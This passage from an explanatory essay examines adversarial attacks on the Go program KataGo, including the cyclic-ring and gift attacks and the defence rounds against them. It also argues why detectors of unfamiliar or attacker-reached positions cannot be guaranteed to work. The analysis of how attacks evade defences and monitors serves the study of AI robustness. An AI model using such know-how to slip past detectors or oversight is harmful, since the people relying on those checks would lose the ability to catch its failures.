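| The same (December 2023) | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Positions from those two attacks added (May 2024) | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, with a small inner group | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| The same | Cyclic, with many exposed stones | 512 | 81% | 5% |
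| Transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The gift attack is the only new attack in the table that does not use a ring. KataGo needlessly gives the attacker two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops KataGo from recapturing. A person would avoid the loss by not giving away the stones.

The defences worked against the attacks they were built for. After KataGo's developers added positions from the gift attack and the December 2023 cyclic attack, the gift attacker's win rate fell from 91% to 0% and the cyclic attacker's from 65% to 3%. A new cyclic attacker then won 75% of games at 4,096 visits. Defences also made some attacks less robust to search. For example, the attacker that left many stones exposed won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

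Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 5,114 GPU-days of training, while learning to stop them took 282. The final defender beat all the attackers it had trained against, but the last attacker won most games against it at 4,096 visits. To a human player, that attacker's ring differed only slightly from the earlier ones.

Pelrine reproduced several of these attacks by hand. He beat the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits on his third attempt with the larger ring, and the transformer at 65,536 visits. The gift attack worked for him only when KataGo used almost no search.

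### Where matters stood in 2026

The newest version of KataGo that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. KataGo's training site lists much stronger networks since then, including a large one added in April 2026, and AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* describes the release of a transformer version. The published win rates do not apply to these networks. But greater strength and a new architecture are not good reasons to expect immunity, since neither has provided it before. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a mix of convolutional and transformer architectures, which Tseng and colleagues describe as more robust but still vulnerable to cyclic positions.

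David Wu, who created KataGo, discusses circular groups as a continuing weakness of Go programs in Go Magic's undated interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. In an August 2026 livestream, the former world champion Ke Jie said that people can beat the best programs by deliberately playing weak, messy moves, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). The method he described resembles the earlier attacks, but he did not report a test of it against a current network.

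A better-known human victory is weaker evidence of a blind spot. *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reports that the top-ranked player Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo by two games to one in July 2026. Shin started with two extra stones, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). In the second game, he planned to simplify the position and protect this lead.

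### What a lost game shows about detection

These attacks show that a program can be strong enough to beat every human and still play badly in positions an opponent can reach. As Tseng and colleagues trained their transformer, it became stronger at ordinary Go but also lost more often to the original cyclic attacker.

Self-play can also leave gaps that people can find without an attacking program. KataGo starts about 14% of its self-play games from positions that rarely arise otherwise, partly to learn a difficult opening called the Flying Dagger. The transformer, which trained without these positions, lost to the professional Ryan Li when he played this opening. It won a second game in which he agreed to avoid it.

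However, neither paper tested a theorem about detection or attached a detector to KataGo. The losses show that KataGo plays badly in some reachable positions, but a separate detector might have flagged those positions in time.

Some evidence suggests that KataGo's network contains useful information for such a detector. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on a cyclic position and on a position that differed only by one stone that broke the ring, and found clear differences in a few channels of layer 26. But they already knew which shape to look for, much like the researchers who trained classifiers on labelled OOD images. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning would have been a poor warning signal, since it was usually highest when the program was in danger.

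Whether a position comes from the training source may also be the wrong thing to test here. Between the time its developers introduced cyclic positions and May 2024, KataGo trained on about 1.26 billion rows of data, each containing one position and the answers the network should learn. If 0.08% of these rows came from games with cyclic starts, about a million did. Cyclic positions were then part of the training distribution, so a detector could correctly accept one as in-distribution and KataGo could still lose from it.

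Wu has suggested that convolutional networks learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, which fails on large rings. The transformer's losses show that the problem is not specific to convolutional networks, but the transformer may have learned a similar method. If so, the two kinds of network share the kind of flaw that the voting defence against backdoors can miss.

### The theorems' assumptions on a Go board

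| Assumption | Does it hold in Go? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finitely many states | Yes | There are far too many for the resulting guarantee to be useful |
| A gap between familiar and unfamiliar states | Not if distance counts stones | One legal move can lead from a familiar position to an unfamiliar one |
| A limit on how concentrated the OOD source is | No | An opponent can repeat a winning line, and one attacker built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time |
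| Test inputs available in advance | Only when reviewing finished games | The program must move before it sees the rest of the game |
| A trigger drawn at random | No | Attackers train for hundreds of GPU-days to find positions that work |
| A mentor who knows the right move | In some positions | Amateurs know how to answer the cyclic attack, but cannot improve most of KataGo's other moves |

The first two rows need more explanation because Go seems at first to fit both assumptions. The board is finite, and it is easy to count the points on which two positions differ.

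### Positions on the board and positions in training

Wang and colleagues cite an estimate of about 10^172 possible states. This is close to 3^361, the number of ways to make each of the 361 points black, white or empty. Most of these arrangements are illegal. In 2016, John Tromp finished computing the exact number of legal positions, which is about 2.1 × 10^170.

KataGo's public training run began in November 2020 and has since produced 4,735,777,732 rows of data from 95,347,160 self-play games. An earlier run contributed about 1.2 billion more. Together, these roughly 6 billion rows cover at most 3 × 10^−161 of the legal Go positions. The fraction is still tiny if positions examined during search are included. At 300 moves per game and 2,000 visits per move, the search in the public run would have examined about 6 × 10^13 positions.

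Detection is formally learnable on a finite board if the learner can use nearly every possible rule. By the bound for finitely many inputs, a learner that memorises positions needs about 37 examples per legal position, or 8 × 10^171 in total, to guarantee an expected false alarm rate of 1%. Collecting them would take about 10^165 weeks at the training site's recent rate of 7.7 million rows a week.

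Memorising would work badly even though this is a worst-case bound and self-play visits some positions far more often than others. Suppose we remove one randomly chosen position from the training record and test the learner on it. The learner flags it exactly when it appears nowhere else in the record, so the false alarm rate is roughly the share of positions that occur only once. Since games of Go rarely coincide beyond the opening, the learner would flag nearly every position in the middle of an ordinary game.

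Most legal positions will never arise in play, so it is fairer to count only those an opponent can reach. Suppose the opponent starts and the agent always gives the same reply to the same moves. The opponent has 361 choices for its first stone, then 359, 357, 355 and 353. The same five stones can be played in at most 120 orders, so, ignoring captures, the opponent's first five moves can lead to at least 48 billion different positions, about eight times the number of training rows.

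Even these figures understate the number of states, because the rule against repetition, which the gift attack exploits, makes the legal moves depend on earlier positions as well as the current one.

A learner that generalises does not need to see every position, and KataGo plays superbly in billions of positions it has never seen. The number of possible Go positions therefore rules out only a guarantee based on having seen them all. A guarantee for a learner that generalises would need some measure of similarity between positions, and the distance between boards is the obvious candidate.

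### Why one stone can matter so much

Suppose White has surrounded a group of 20 black stones, the only space inside the group is three points in a row, and it is White's turn. If Black already has a stone on the middle point, the group has two separate holes, which Go players call eyes. White can never fill both, so the group is safe. If the middle point is empty, White plays there and the group is lost. That one stone changes the final score by more than 40 points.

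Two ordinary self-play positions after 100 moves can both be familiar even if they differ on more than a hundred points. A nearest-neighbour detector that tolerates a difference of just one stone can already confuse a safe group with a lost one, but it may have to tolerate a far larger difference to recognise a new, ordinary game, so no distance threshold works well.

The same problem arises if the detector only has to predict the agent's errors. Tseng and colleagues constructed a cyclic position on an 11-by-11 board in which Black is winning. At 512 visits, their transformer program estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9%. When they changed one stone to break the ring, Black was still winning, but the program's estimate fell to 1.7%. A correct detector would flag only the first position.

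A trained network's internal features might give a better measure of distance, but they would come from the same network that misevaluates rings of stones.

### What could replace universal detection in a game

A program doesn't need a detector on a board small enough to solve exhaustively. Erik van der Werf's program solved Go on a 5-by-5 board in 2002. That board has about 4 × 10^11 legal positions, while a 9-by-9 board has about 10^38. Wu describes even the 8-by-8 game as only tentatively solved. For 9-by-9, KataGo's opening books rely on very heavy search. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports that most lines judged to be draws remained stable in the new version, but some evaluations changed substantially. Heavy search can therefore reduce errors without proving that none remain. Small boards are also a poor place to look for these attacks, since none of Tseng and colleagues'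 attackers won with its characteristic method on boards smaller than 11 by 11.

An easier option is to prove something about a restricted set of positions. The restriction on passing, for example, relies on a definition of territory that the opponent cannot take even if the owner keeps passing. It stopped the passing attack and weakened KataGo only slightly. The restricted version won 461 of 1,000 games against the unrestricted one at 2,048 visits. Similarly, an exact solver exists for endgames that split into independent parts, and *Analysing KataGo* (2024) uses it to compare KataGo's moves with perfect play. But such proofs cover only the positions in the restricted set. After the restriction on passing was added, the next attacker won with rings instead.

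A third option is to bound the false alarm rate and measure the miss rate. Conformal p-values calibrated on complete games of self-play already provide the bound. A developer could then estimate the miss rate on games won by known attackers, each time designing the detector without one attacker and testing it on that one to imitate a new attack. Tseng and colleagues' attackers would make a useful test set, though each should first train against KataGo with the detector attached. This would take a lot of compute, as the 5,114 GPU-days show, and the measured miss rate would apply only to those attackers. For example, the May 2024 version of KataGo had almost stopped losing to the two latest known attackers when a new one beat it in most games.

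The program could also defer to a deeper search. On the 11-by-11 board, raising the search from 512 to 2,048 visits lowered the estimate of White's chance of winning from 79.9% to 6.5%, which is close to correct. But against the original cyclic attacker, KataGo still lost 72% of games when its search was raised from 4,096 to ten million visits, which took about 2,400 times as much computation. If a detector sent just 5% of moves to the ten-million-visit search, the average move would take about 120 times as much computation as it does with 4,096 visits.

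Deferring to a person would work better against the known attacks, because amateurs can counter nearly all of them. Tseng and colleagues use this idea to define a "human-robust" program as one that never reaches a point in a game where an ordinary skilled player could take over and reliably do much better. Their definition lets an observer who knows everything choose when the person takes over. In a real game, a detector would have to choose, and each false alarm would replace a superhuman move with an amateur's.
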